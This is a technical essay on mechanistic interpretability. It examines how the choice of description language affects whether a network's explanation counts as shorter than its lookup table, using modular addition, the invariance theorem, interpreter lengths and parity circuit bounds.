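# Choosing a description language for measuring the length of a neural network explanation

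## Explanations, lookup tables and the language they are written in

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple arithmetic operations. A training procedure adjusts its numbers, called weights, little by little until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. No one writes the resulting computation by hand, and very different computations can give the right answers on those examples. The network may have stored the answers one by one, or it may have learned a rule that produces them and also gives correct answers outside the examples. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, needs a way to tell these two cases apart.

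One proposed test compares the length of an explanation of the network with the length of a lookup table, which is a plain list of the network's answers. If the explanation is much shorter, that counts as evidence that the network uses a general rule. But an explanation that is short in one language can be long in another, so the result may reflect only the choice of language and not the network.

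### Two tables

Much of the work on this question uses addition modulo a fixed number. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 110 + 5 gives 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon answered the training pairs correctly but still failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the withheld pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

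The lookup table of such a network lists its output for every input in the covered range, with no rule connecting the entries. If the order of the inputs is fixed beforehand, only the outputs need writing down. A bit is one binary digit, and picking one option out of *m* costs log₂(*m*) bits, so each entry costs log₂(113), about 6.82 bits, and the whole table costs

12,769 × log₂(113) ≈ 87,000 bits.

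(The fractions of a bit are legitimate because one can write the table as a single long number in base 113. A cruder code with seven whole bits per entry would take 89,383.)

Single-digit addition has 100 input pairs and 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, so its table takes 100 × log₂(19), or about 425 bits. The first table is about two hundred times as long as this one, though the rules behind them are about equally easy to state.

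Neither table is the shortest possible list. Since *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, the modular case needs only 6,441 entries, or about 44,000 bits. In the single-digit case, the sum 9 appears ten times and the sum 0 once, so a code that gives shorter words to more common sums would reduce the length from 425 bits to about 403, not counting the bits needed to describe the frequencies. These savings exploit regularities in the answers, which the table in the test does not do, so its length depends only on the number of inputs and outputs.

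Every network has a table of this kind once its inputs are restricted to a finite list. In a post on how language models recall facts, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind added that each neuron is also a lookup table on such a list, and that the network's output is a sum of these tables. This holds for networks that generalise as well as for those that memorise. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits can be written as a table over the 70,000 images of a standard collection. The existence of an exact table therefore doesn't show whether a network generalises or memorises, and what matters is whether a much shorter description gives the same outputs.

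### Why a short description counts as evidence

The idea behind the test comes from the theory of data compression. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald writes that any regularity in data can be used to describe the data in fewer symbols. His simplest example is a sequence of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001 throughout, which a one-line program can print. The shortest program that prints a sequence of coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence, because it can do little except contain the sequence and print it.

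Here, a *description language* consists of *primitives*, rules for combining them, and a code that gives every finished description a length in bits. Primitives are the operations, objects or concepts that a description may use without defining them. When the language is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's *Kolmogorov complexity* in that language. No program can compute this quantity for every object. In practice, therefore, a known explanation gives only an upper limit on the shortest length, and a failed search for a short explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

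Finding a short description is better evidence, because short descriptions are scarce. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ strings of *k* bits or less, and in a given language each describes at most one table. So among all possible tables of a given size, fewer than one in 500,000 has a description that saves 20 bits or more. A saving of thousands of bits is practically never an accident. This argument only holds if the language is chosen before looking at the table, since someone who chooses it afterwards can give any one table a short description.

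For the modular network, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts the full table, which has *p*² entries for a prime *p*, with a rule that consists of one shared operation. An explanation of 500 bits would have less than a twentieth of a bit for each of the 12,769 pairs, so it would have to reuse the same operations rather than treat the pairs separately. By contrast, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes memorisation as a distributed lookup table that holds enough about each training pair to return its label but gives no particular reason to expect success on a withheld pair.

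A short description may not describe the right rule. A network that answers 0 to every question, for example, has a very short description. Brevity alone also doesn't amount to understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tie explanation closely to compression in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they point out that a zip file is also a compression, and that it is far from obvious that anyone understands a file better after zipping it.

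### Function, mechanism and run

Suppose somebody offers "*a* + *b* mod 113" as an explanation of the trained network. The formula is short, but it describes only the input-output function, meaning which answer goes with which pair. It fits every network that gets all the pairs right, including a lookup table whose weights store all 12,769 answers. The formula is short because modular addition is simple to describe, so its length doesn't measure how simple the network's internal computation is.

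A claim about the mechanism, the network's internal computation, has to meet a stricter standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) on the inputs in question. Running a faithful description of the mechanism on every input recovers the function, but the function alone does not reveal the mechanism. So if an explanation of the mechanism is shorter than the lookup table, the function also has a short description, but a short description of the function does not guarantee a short explanation of the mechanism.

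Testing a network on withheld pairs helps somewhat. A network that has seen 30% of the pairs and answers the rest correctly can hardly be relying on memorised answers alone, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the modulus-113 network as having gone beyond memorising the addition table. But the test doesn't show which rule the network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and reported two procedures, both of which represent each number as a point on a circle. In Clock, the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. In Pizza, it averages the two points and determines which slice of the disc contains the average, for which an absolute value is enough. The two formulas predict different scores for the candidate answers, even when they select the same answer.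 When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of their networks, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in those scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They examined the trained Clock and Pizza models published by Zhong and colleagues, looking at groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. They found nearly the same flat disc in the first layer after attention in both models, with two dimensions covering more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in training. Their evidence is strong for the networks they studied, though it concerns what the layers represent more directly than every later step of the computation. The two groups agree completely on the function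 and disagree only about what happens inside the network, which "*a* + *b* mod 59" does not describe. Even internal evidence may not identify a single algorithm, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports small networks in which several algorithms align perfectly with the same neural computation.

Besides the function and the mechanism, one can describe the run, which is the record of what every part of the network did on every input of a dataset. The three differ greatly in size. For Nanda and colleagues' network, the outputs take 87,000 bits. The dimensions they give imply somewhat over 220,000 weights, which take about 7 million bits at 32 bits each. The run is larger still, since the 512 units of one hidden layer alone produce about 6.5 million numbers over the 12,769 inputs, or about 200 million bits at the same precision.

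So it matters which baseline an explanation has to beat. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses explanations to prove how well a small network performs. It starts from a brute-force proof that runs the network as a black box on every possible input, then looks for shorter proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism. Its baseline is therefore a computation, and it uses the amount of computation to approximate proof length. A table of outputs is a much harder baseline to beat. An explanation of the mechanism must include internal detail that the table leaves out, so it could compress the run a thousandfold and still be longer than the table's 87,000 bits.

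### Rules with exceptions

Real networks seldom follow a rule perfectly, and some tasks can't be done by a rule alone. The Google DeepMind team gives English plurals as an example. Adding "s" works for most nouns, but the plurals of words like "child" have to be memorised. An explanation of a network that forms plurals would naturally combine a rule with a list of exceptions, and the question is how much the list should add to the explanation's length.

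The standard answer is a *two-part code*. The first part describes a hypothesis *H*, here the rule, and the second describes the data *D* with the help of the hypothesis, so that the total is

L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*).

The second part lists only the rule's errors. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply this to networks in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Their first term is the complexity of the explanation, and their second is the length of the corrections needed to make it match the model. Errors are judged against the network's actual behaviour, so if the network wrongly answers 3 to 110 + 5, an explanation that gives the correct sum is in error, and the list of corrections must contain the 3. Gauderis and colleagues then prefer to set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation above it. Adding the two terms is cleaner when comparing an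 explanation with a lookup table, because the table has no errors and an explanation could otherwise be short by being wrong. Explanation length will therefore always include the corrections, and the *margin* is the length of the table minus the explanation length.

In modular addition, an exception takes about 20.5 bits, with 13.6 to identify the pair among 12,769 and 6.8 to give the corrected output. This is three times the length of an ordinary table entry, so a list of exceptions for a third of the pairs is as long as the whole table, which is about 87,000 bits. A hundred exceptions take only about 2,050 bits. In single-digit addition, an exception takes about 10.9 bits, so a list of 39 is as long as the 425-bit table.

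The order of the exceptions carries no information, so their addresses can be specified together as a set, which takes fewer bits than writing each one separately. A hundred exceptions then take about 1,520 bits. This change can determine whether the explanation is shorter than the table. Suppose that Nanda and colleagues' network, before it generalises, answers its roughly 3,830 training pairs correctly and all 8,940 or so withheld pairs wrongly, without any pattern in the mistakes. The rule "*a* + *b* mod 113" with separately addressed exceptions then takes around 183,000 bits, more than twice the table. With the addresses written jointly, the exceptions take about 72,000 bits, which saves some 15,000 bits over the table, less the length of the rule. Yet by assumption this network has only memorised. The saving arises because the people who made the training set used the rule to produce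 its answers. After the network generalises, the list of exceptions all but disappears and the saving approaches the full 87,000 bits. The size of the saving is therefore a better guide here than its sign to whether the network has generalised, at least so long as the explanation covers outputs only.

All these figures come from counting inputs, outputs and errors. They don't include the length of the rule itself, which depends on the description language. In a language with modular addition among its primitives, "*a* + *b* mod 113" takes little more than the few bits that specify 113. In a language that offers only elementary logical operations, the same rule has to be written as a circuit built from them. Grünwald warns of this difficulty with two-part codes, where a fixed hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, which puts the procedure in danger of becoming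 arbitrary.

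## The invariance theorem and the size of its constant

The length of a rule can depend on the language it is written in. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the invariance theorem of Kolmogorov complexity limits the difference to a fixed number of bits, whatever the rule. An explanation that is shorter than a lookup table by more than this number in one language will therefore also be shorter in the other.

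### The theorem and its proof

Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of an object x in the language U, the length of its shortest program there. The object can be anything that fits in a string of bits, such as the list of a network's outputs. If U is universal, then for every other programming language V there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

The constant depends on U and V but not on x.

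To prove the inequality, let p be the shortest program for x in V. Since U is universal, it has an interpreter for V, a program i that reads any V program and produces the same output V would. When U runs i followed by p, it prints x. This combined program has length |i| + K_V(x), and the shortest U program for x cannot be longer than that. So the inequality holds with c equal to |i|, the length of the interpreter. If V is also universal, the same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for U written in V, whose length can be very different from |i|.

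Solomonoff published this argument in 1964 and called the string in front the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the theorem independently in 1965 and 1966. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains that if U is the programming language LISP, the constant is the length of a LISP program that interprets the other language.

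The notation of Müller, in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, makes the direction of the translation visible. He writes K_U(V) for the length of the shortest string that makes U behave exactly like V, which is the interpreter constant. The theorem then becomes

K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x).

K_U(V) is the length of the shortest program for U that simulates V, and K_V(U) is the length of the shortest program for V that simulates U. Much of what follows depends on this distinction.

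The proof works for any program p, not just the shortest. A 500-bit explanation in V therefore becomes an explanation of at most 500 + K_U(V) bits in U, even if nobody knows whether a shorter one exists. If an explanation consists of a rule and a list of corrections, the interpreter's length is added only once, because the same interpreter reads both. The theorem also covers explanations of the mechanism if x contains both the outputs and the intermediate values that the explanation has to reproduce.

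The ability to compute everything is not enough for the theorem, however. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a machine that can simulate every other machine but accepts the simulated machine's input only as a row of ones, whose length is the number that the input stands for. An input of 20 bits then turns into more than a million ones, and each further bit doubles the row, so no constant covers the difference. A universal language in the sense used here has to accept the other language's program unchanged behind the interpreter. (A language that can't run interpreters at all has no such guarantee either.)

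Even among languages that meet this condition, the exact length of a shortest program depends on which language is chosen. Bauwens and colleagues point out that every string has even complexity in some universal languages and odd complexity in others. They call a statement O(1)-robust if adding a bounded number of bits to the complexities cannot make it false. For a single table, the statement "the explanation is shorter than the table" is not robust in this sense, because adding a large enough constant would make it false.

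The table for addition modulo *p* takes *p*² log₂(*p*) bits, while the rule only has to contain the number *p*, which takes roughly log₂(*p*) bits on top of a fixed amount. So in every universal language, the rule is shorter than the table for all moduli beyond a certain size. But the theorem doesn't give that size, so it doesn't establish that the rule is shorter for the one modulus a network was trained on.

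### A language with the answer built in

The constant is a definite number once someone has named the two languages, but there is no largest constant over all pairs of languages. Müller shows this with a simple construction. Toss a coin a million times and call the resulting string s. An ordinary universal machine, which he calls U_nice, almost certainly has no program for s much shorter than a million bits. Now build a second machine, U_bad, that works as follows:

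- On the input 0, it prints s.
- On an input that begins with 1, it drops the 1 and does what U_nice would do with the rest.
- On any other input, it produces nothing.

U_bad is universal because it can compute anything U_nice can, using a program one bit longer. But the complexity of s is about a million bits on U_nice and one bit on U_bad.

The interpreters that let each machine run the other are just as unequal in length. U_bad needs one bit to run U_nice. In the other direction, the theorem gives K_nice(s) ≤ K_nice(U_bad) + 1, so U_nice needs about a million bits to run U_bad. This is because an interpreter for U_bad has to contain s. A longer string would make the constant larger, and the string can be any length. *LT^2C^2* (2013) makes the general point that, for any given sequence, there is a machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity.

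Changing the machine can also reverse which of two strings is simpler. Suppose that another string y has a complexity of 1,000 bits on U_nice, far less than s. On U_bad, y takes 1,001 bits and s takes one. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, note that for any two strings of unequal complexity, one can construct a universal machine on which their order is reversed. The complexity of the long program is "buried" in the machine, so the length of the short program does not include it.

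For a network that has memorised 12,769 random answers, the same construction gives a universal language in which a single bit stands for the whole 87,000-bit table. No one would seriously propose this language, but it differs only in degree from one whose designer has looked at the network and added a primitive tailored to it. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity doesn't rule out either language. Müller tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, which would have given U_bad little weight, but the attempt failed for the set of all machines.

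Müller's construction depends on building the machine after the coin tosses. A U_bad built before the tosses, with some other string inside, would almost certainly have no short program for the resulting sequence either.

### How long real interpreters are

Kolmogorov expected the constant to matter little in practice. In a passage that Bauwens and colleagues quote, he predicts that complexities measured in different "reasonable" languages will differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so a quantity like the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. One can check this by writing interpreters and counting their bits.

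In binary lambda calculus, which the computer scientist John Tromp designed for this kind of measurement, a program can only define a function, apply one function to another, or refer to a variable. The code uses 00 for a definition, 01 for an application, and a row of ones followed by a zero for a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is therefore 0010, which is four bits long.

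*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives a 210-bit interpreter for this language, written in the language itself. Extending it to a complete universal machine, which reads a program and passes it the remaining input, brings the length to 236 bits. Tromp's later page, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives a complete machine of 232 bits. The added part is the same in both machines, so the later interpreter takes 206 bits, four fewer than the 210 Tromp had conjectured in 2006 to be the minimum. The interpreter constant is the length of the shortest possible interpreter, so published sizes are only upper bounds on it.

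The length of an interpreter written in the language it interprets is a useful measure of how compact that language is, but changing languages requires an interpreter for one language written in another. Tromp's interpreter for combinatory logic, a language that builds every program from two fixed functions, takes only 124 bits of binary lambda calculus. His interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight instructions, takes 829 bits in a variant of binary lambda calculus that reads whole bytes. He leaves the reverse interpreter, written in Brainfuck, as an exercise.

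An interpreter for binary lambda calculus is longer when written in a more familiar language. Justine (2022), in *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes*, presents one in the machine code of ordinary Linux computers. An entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, implements one in 650 bytes of C, not counting layout.

| Language that the interpreter runs | Language of the interpreter | Length in bits | Source |
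|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 124 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | Binary lambda calculus | 210, later 206 | Tromp |
| Combinatory logic | Combinatory logic | 263 | Tromp |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 | Tromp |
| Brainfuck | Brainfuck | 1,269 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | x86-64 machine code | 3,064 | Justine |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 | IOCCC |
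| Turing machines | Turing machine (Roger Penrose's design) | 5,495 | Tromp |

These figures range from about a hundred bits to a few thousand, not far from what Kolmogorov expected, but the interpreters all run very small languages. LambdaLisp, an interpreter for a well-equipped version of LISP written in binary lambda calculus, takes 163,654 bits. Much of that length implements features that a bare LISP could omit, so the figure reflects the size of this particular version. Large constants arise because a small language needs a long program to run a language with many built-in features. C has far more built in than binary lambda calculus and can run it with a program of 5,200 bits.

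### Long strings and short strings

Tromp also gives an example where three codes can be compared on the same object, a string of 65,536 ones. Binary lambda calculus describes it in 55 bits, while the common compression programs gzip and bzip2 take 344 and 352 bits. The longest description is more than six times as long as the shortest, but all three are over 65,000 bits shorter than the string.

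A fair count should include the decompression instructions as well as the compressed string, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) does. This would raise the two larger figures by the length of a decompression program, and a string this long leaves plenty of room for one.

The invariance theorem gives no useful guarantee for short strings, so Delahaye and Zenil (2011) tried to measure their complexity in another way. In *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, they ran all 11,019,960,576 Turing machines with four states and two symbols. A machine this small that has not halted after 107 steps never will, so they could tell which ones halt. They counted how often each output string appeared and converted the frequencies into bits, on the principle that random programs produce simple strings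 more often than complex ones.

The string of seven zeros came out at 18.03 bits, and 0001011, one of the least regular strings of that length, at 21.57. Both values are far above the seven bits needed to write either string down, because the conversion leaves an unknown additive constant in every value, so the paper relies on the ranking. But only 3.5 bits separate the most regular seven-bit string from the least regular one, and even a 210-bit interpreter is about sixty times as long as that difference.

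The ranking can also change from one kind of machine to another. Delahaye and Zenil (2008) compared 4,096 two-state Turing machines with 256 cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. They grouped each output string with its mirror image and its complement, then ranked the strings of each length by frequency. They calculated the rank correlation between the two kinds of machine, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.94 for strings of four bits, 0.44 for six bits, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for seven to twelve bits.

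The two kinds of machine agree considerably, but they still rank many strings in a different order. Machines of the same kind agree more closely. In the 2011 experiment, the rankings from three-state and four-state Turing machines had a correlation of 0.98, with 17 of 128 strings out of place. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) also reports a very small constant between the results for different numbers of states. Every three-state machine counts as a four-state machine with an unused state, however, which weakens this evidence. None of these results limits the constant for a language that works quite differently from a Turing machine.

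### The margin rule

The theorem leads to a simple condition for when a comparison with a lookup table survives a change of language. Let T be the length of the table, which is the same in every language, and let L_U be the length of an explanation in the language U. Its margin is M_U = T − L_U. To use the explanation in V, put an interpreter for U in front of it. The new explanation has at most L_U + K_V(U) bits, so the best margin in V satisfies

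M_V ≥ M_U − K_V(U).

Therefore, if the explanation is shorter than the table in U by more than the length of an interpreter for U written in V, it is also shorter than the table in V.

If the margin is smaller than that, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the verdict need not change. V may be able to express the same explanation more briefly, since it only has to reproduce the parts of U that the explanation uses.

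The opposite verdict, "no short explanation exists", depends on the opposite cost. Rearranging the theorem gives

K_V(x) ≥ K_U(x) − K_U(V).

A finding that no short program prints a network's table never holds for all languages. Suppose that no program in U shorter than 80,000 bits prints the table. If an interpreter for V can be written in U in 829 bits, no program in V shorter than 79,171 bits prints it either. But if V has the table built in, the interpreter needs about 80,000 bits or more. The lower limit for V then drops to about zero or below, which is consistent with a one-bit program in V printing the table.

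A positive verdict is better protected. If the one-bit program in the language with the memorised table is treated as an explanation, its margin in that language is almost the full 87,000 bits. But an ordinary language would need an interpreter of about the same length, so the verdict does not carry over under the rule. Comparing the interpreter's length with the margin shows that the explanation has compressed nothing.

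A positive verdict is therefore most useful when it comes from a plain language. C needs 5,200 bits to run binary lambda calculus, so an explanation that is 10,000 bits shorter than the table in binary lambda calculus is also shorter in C. An explanation in the well-equipped LISP would have to be more than 163,654 bits shorter than the table before LambdaLisp could guarantee the same result in binary lambda calculus. Negative verdicts are more useful from a language with many primitives, because if that language has no short description of a table, neither does a plain language that it can run with a short interpreter.

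Comparing two networks with each other is harder than comparing one network with a table, because both lengths can change with the language. Let x and y be the output lists of the two networks, and suppose that x is simpler in U. In V, the complexity of x may be higher by up to K_V(U), while that of y may be lower by up to K_U(V). The order is safe only if

K_U(y) − K_U(x) > K_V(U) + K_U(V).

So the difference between the two explanations' lengths has to exceed the sum of both interpreter constants to guarantee the same ordering in both languages. The claim that one network's explanation is shorter than another's is more sensitive to the choice of language than the claim that an explanation is shorter than the table, even when the differences in bits are the same.

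### The rule applied to the two tables

For addition modulo 113, the lookup table has about 87,000 bits. An explanation of 1,000 bits, which is generous for a rule without exceptions, leaves a margin of about 86,000. The longest interpreter in the table above, at 5,495 bits, takes up just over 6% of that margin. The explanation would still be shorter than the lookup table if Kolmogorov had been too optimistic and the constant were several tens of thousands of bits. LambdaLisp's 163,654 bits exceed the margin, so an explanation that uses the full LambdaLisp language is not guaranteed to be shorter than the lookup table in binary lambda calculus until someone translates it more compactly.

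The table for single-digit addition has only 425 bits, so no explanation can have a larger margin than that. If a rule takes 100 bits in some language, the margin is 325 bits. Switching to a language that needs a 210-bit interpreter still guarantees a margin of 115 bits. An 829-bit interpreter would remove the guarantee even if the rule took no bits. The verdict is less secure than for modular addition only because the table is so short.

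A verdict can stay the same when the language changes and still not show that a network generalises. For example, the saving for the memorising network with jointly addressed exceptions was about 15,000 bits minus the length of the rule. If the rule takes 1,000 bits, the saving is about 14,000 bits, more than twice the length of the longest interpreter in the table above.

### How far the constant moves the break-even point

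One can also express the constant as a number of table entries. Let each entry take *b* bits and let the explanation have a fixed length L, with no exceptions. A table of *n* entries has *nb* bits, so the explanation breaks even at *n* = L/*b* and beats any longer table. If a change of language adds c bits to the explanation, the break-even point becomes (L + c)/*b*. It moves by

c/*b* entries.

The interpreters above move it as follows, with *b* = 6.82 for addition modulo 113 and *b* = 4.25 for single-digit addition. The last column gives the smallest modulus for which the complete addition table is longer than the constant, ignoring the length of the rule.

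| Constant c in bits | Shift for addition modulo 113 | Shift for single-digit addition | Smallest modulus with a longer table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 31 entries | 49 entries | 9 |
| 829 | 122 entries | 195 entries | 15 |
| 3,064 | 449 entries | 721 entries | 26 |
| 5,495 | 806 entries | 1,294 entries | 34 |
| 163,654 | 23,996 entries | 38,526 entries | 151 |

The complete table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries, so a shift of 122 entries is less than 1% of the table. For single-digit addition, the same interpreter moves the break-even point to at least 195 entries, but the complete table has only 100, one for each pair of digits.

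The last column grows slowly because the number of pairs increases with the square of the modulus. From the first row to the last, the constant grows almost 800-fold, while the modulus rises only from 9 to 151. A larger version of a task can therefore offset even a very long interpreter, provided that the task has a natural way to grow, a network performs the larger version, and the explanation does not grow with it.

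Exceptions increase the number of entries needed to offset the interpreter's length. If a tenth of the answers modulo 113 are exceptions, at 20.5 bits each, they add about 2.05 bits per entry, and the rule saves only 4.77 bits per entry instead of 6.82. The 829-bit interpreter then moves the break-even point by 174 entries instead of 122. Once a third of the answers are exceptions, the rule no longer saves any bits per entry, so adding entries cannot offset the constant.

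## When the language is not universal

The margin rule depends on an interpreter, which most languages used to explain networks cannot express. A weighted list of features, a circuit with a fixed number of layers, and a sum of functions from a given list can describe input-output tables, but none can run a program. For restricted languages like these, the invariance theorem does not limit how much description lengths can differ between two languages. The difference may be a constant factor, or it may grow with the size of the input.

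The theorem holds in only one direction when one language is universal and the other is restricted. The universal language can run an evaluator for the restricted one, so the margin rule still covers a move from the restricted language to the universal one, with the evaluator as the interpreter. The rule doesn't cover the reverse move, because the restricted language cannot run the universal one. A restricted language may therefore have no short description of a table that a short program can print.

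Many restricted languages are complete, meaning that they can describe every table of a given size. Completeness is weaker than universality. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) explains that circuits need a separate design for each input length, while a single program can handle inputs of every length.

### Parity in three languages

The parity of *n* bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. For 16 bits, the lookup table stores a one-bit answer for each of the 2¹⁶ possible inputs, so it has 65,536 bits.

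A formula combines its inputs with operations, called gates, and each occurrence of an input in the formula counts as one leaf. The XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With XOR as a primitive, the formula x₁ XOR x₂ XOR … XOR x₁₆ computes the parity of 16 bits with 16 leaves. No formula can have fewer, because parity depends on every bit.

Without XOR, the same operation has to be built from AND, OR and NOT:

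x XOR y = (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y).

Both x and y now appear twice. To get the parity of 16 bits, one can join single bits into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on for four rounds. Each round writes both blocks twice, so the joined block has four times as many leaves as either one. The result has 4⁴ = 256 leaves, which is *n*² for *n* = 16.

Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that any formula of AND, OR and NOT that computes the parity of *n* bits has at least *n*² leaves. Rossman (2019), in *Gate elimination and formula lower bounds*, derives the bound by counting pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit and so have opposite parity. Each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ even inputs has *n* such partners, which makes *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs. Khrapchenko's measure is the square of this number divided by the product of the numbers of even and odd inputs, which gives *n*². A single leaf has a measure of at most 1 because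 it depends on only one bit, and joining two formulas with AND or OR gives a measure no greater than the sum of theirs. A formula with a measure of *n*² therefore needs at least *n*² leaves.

An OR of ANDs is more restricted still. It is a list of terms that each require certain bits to be 1 and others to be 0, and the output is 1 if any term holds. Xu gives a short proof that parity needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, each with *n* literals (inputs or their negations). If a term left out a bit, flipping that bit would change the parity but leave the term true. Every term must therefore include all *n* bits, which means it holds for only one input, so each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ odd inputs needs its own term. For 16 bits, this means 32,768 terms and 524,288 literals.

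We can compare these counts with the table only after a code converts them to bits. Suppose one bit marks each symbol of a formula as a gate or a leaf. A leaf takes one more bit for negation and log₂(*n*) bits to name the input. A gate takes one more bit if the only gates are AND and OR, and two more if XOR is also available. The OR of ANDs has a shorter code of one bit per literal, because every term contains all the inputs, which can be listed in order.

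| Inputs | Lookup table | Formula with XOR | Formula without XOR | OR of ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 94 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 61 | 446 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 141 | 2,046 | 524,288 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 317 | 9,214 | 69 billion |

For 16 inputs, the formula with XOR is less than a four-hundredth as long as the table, while the OR of ANDs is eight times as long as the table. Both describe the same function, so the choice of language alone determines whether the description is shorter than the table. Adding inputs makes the OR of ANDs even longer relative to the table, since the ratio is *n*/2 for *n* inputs. Allowing XOR in formulas also changes the result at eight inputs, where the formula with XOR is shorter than the table and the one without it is longer, but by 16 inputs both are shorter.

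Describing the 32,768 terms jointly as a set, as with the exceptions in modular addition, takes only about 65,500 bits. This is almost exactly the length of the lookup table, because a list of all the inputs with the answer 1 is just the table in another form.

### Circuits and the reuse of results

A circuit, unlike a formula, can send the output of one gate to several others. When a circuit builds XOR from AND, OR and NOT, it computes x and y once and uses each of them twice, so each XOR takes three gates, not counting NOT gates. Parity of *n* bits then takes 3(*n* − 1) gates, or 45 for 16 bits. Schnorr proved in 1974 that this is the minimum. In Rossman's version of the proof, fixing a suitable input removes at least three gates and leaves a circuit for the parity of the remaining bits, or for its negation. With XOR as a primitive, 15 gates are enough for 16 bits, so leaving it out triples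 the number of gates, and the factor is the same for any number of inputs.

This holds for gate sets in general. The chapter *Circuit Complexity* in Savage's textbook *Models of Computation* shows that a function's circuit sizes over two complete gate sets differ by at most a constant factor. The proof replaces each gate of one set with a small fixed circuit from the other. In a formula, the same replacement may have to copy everything below the gate, and the copies multiply from level to level. For formulas, Savage shows only that the size in one gate set is at most a fixed power of the size in the other. In the parity example, that power is two.

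Very little reuse is enough to avoid the problem. Savage also shows that if each result feeds at most two gates, the circuit needs to be only a constant factor larger than one with unlimited reuse.

Reuse requires extra bits, because each gate must name the sources of its inputs. If each gate of the 45-gate circuit takes 15 bits (six to name each of its two sources, one to negate each, and one to choose between AND and OR), the circuit takes 675 bits. A similar code takes 210 bits for the 15-gate circuit with XOR. Both are far below 65,536, so the choice of gate set doesn't change the conclusion here.

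The constant-factor bound requires both gate sets to be complete. AND and OR alone cannot express parity, because changing an input from 0 to 1 in a circuit of these gates never changes the output from 1 to 0. One can still compute an explanation length in such a language by adding a list of corrections to a rule. For parity, the rule "always 0" is wrong on half of the inputs, and its list of 32,768 corrections is about as long as the table.

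### Limits on depth

An OR of ANDs is a two-layer circuit whose gates can take any number of inputs. Allowing a third layer makes the description of 16-bit parity shorter than its table instead of longer. If the bits are split into four blocks of four, the overall parity is the parity of the four block parities, which an OR of eight ANDs can express. Each block parity, or its opposite, is an AND of eight ORs. After merging the two neighbouring layers of ANDs, the circuit has 64 ORs at the bottom, eight ANDs above them and a single OR at the top. These 73 gates take roughly 3,300 bits to describe, about a twentieth of the table's length.

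Further layers reduce the size again, but any fixed number of them leaves the growth exponential. Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, showed in the early 1980s that no polynomial number of gates is enough for parity at fixed depth. Yao strengthened the bound, and in 1986 Håstad found its essentially final form. In Xu's version, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT with *d* layers needs at least

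2^(*n*^(1/(*d*−1))/10) gates

for all sufficiently large *n*. Splitting the input into blocks, as above, gives a circuit with at most *n* × 2^(*n*^(1/(*d*−1))) gates, so the power of *n* in the exponent cannot be improved.

Håstad's proof fixes most of the inputs to random values. This usually simplifies the bottom of the circuit so much that an AND of ORs can be rewritten as a small OR of ANDs, or the reverse, and merged with the layer above. Parity does not simplify this way, because fixing some of its bits leaves the parity of the others or its opposite. After enough rounds, the circuit has only two layers and its terms are too short to include all the remaining bits, which contradicts the two-layer result.

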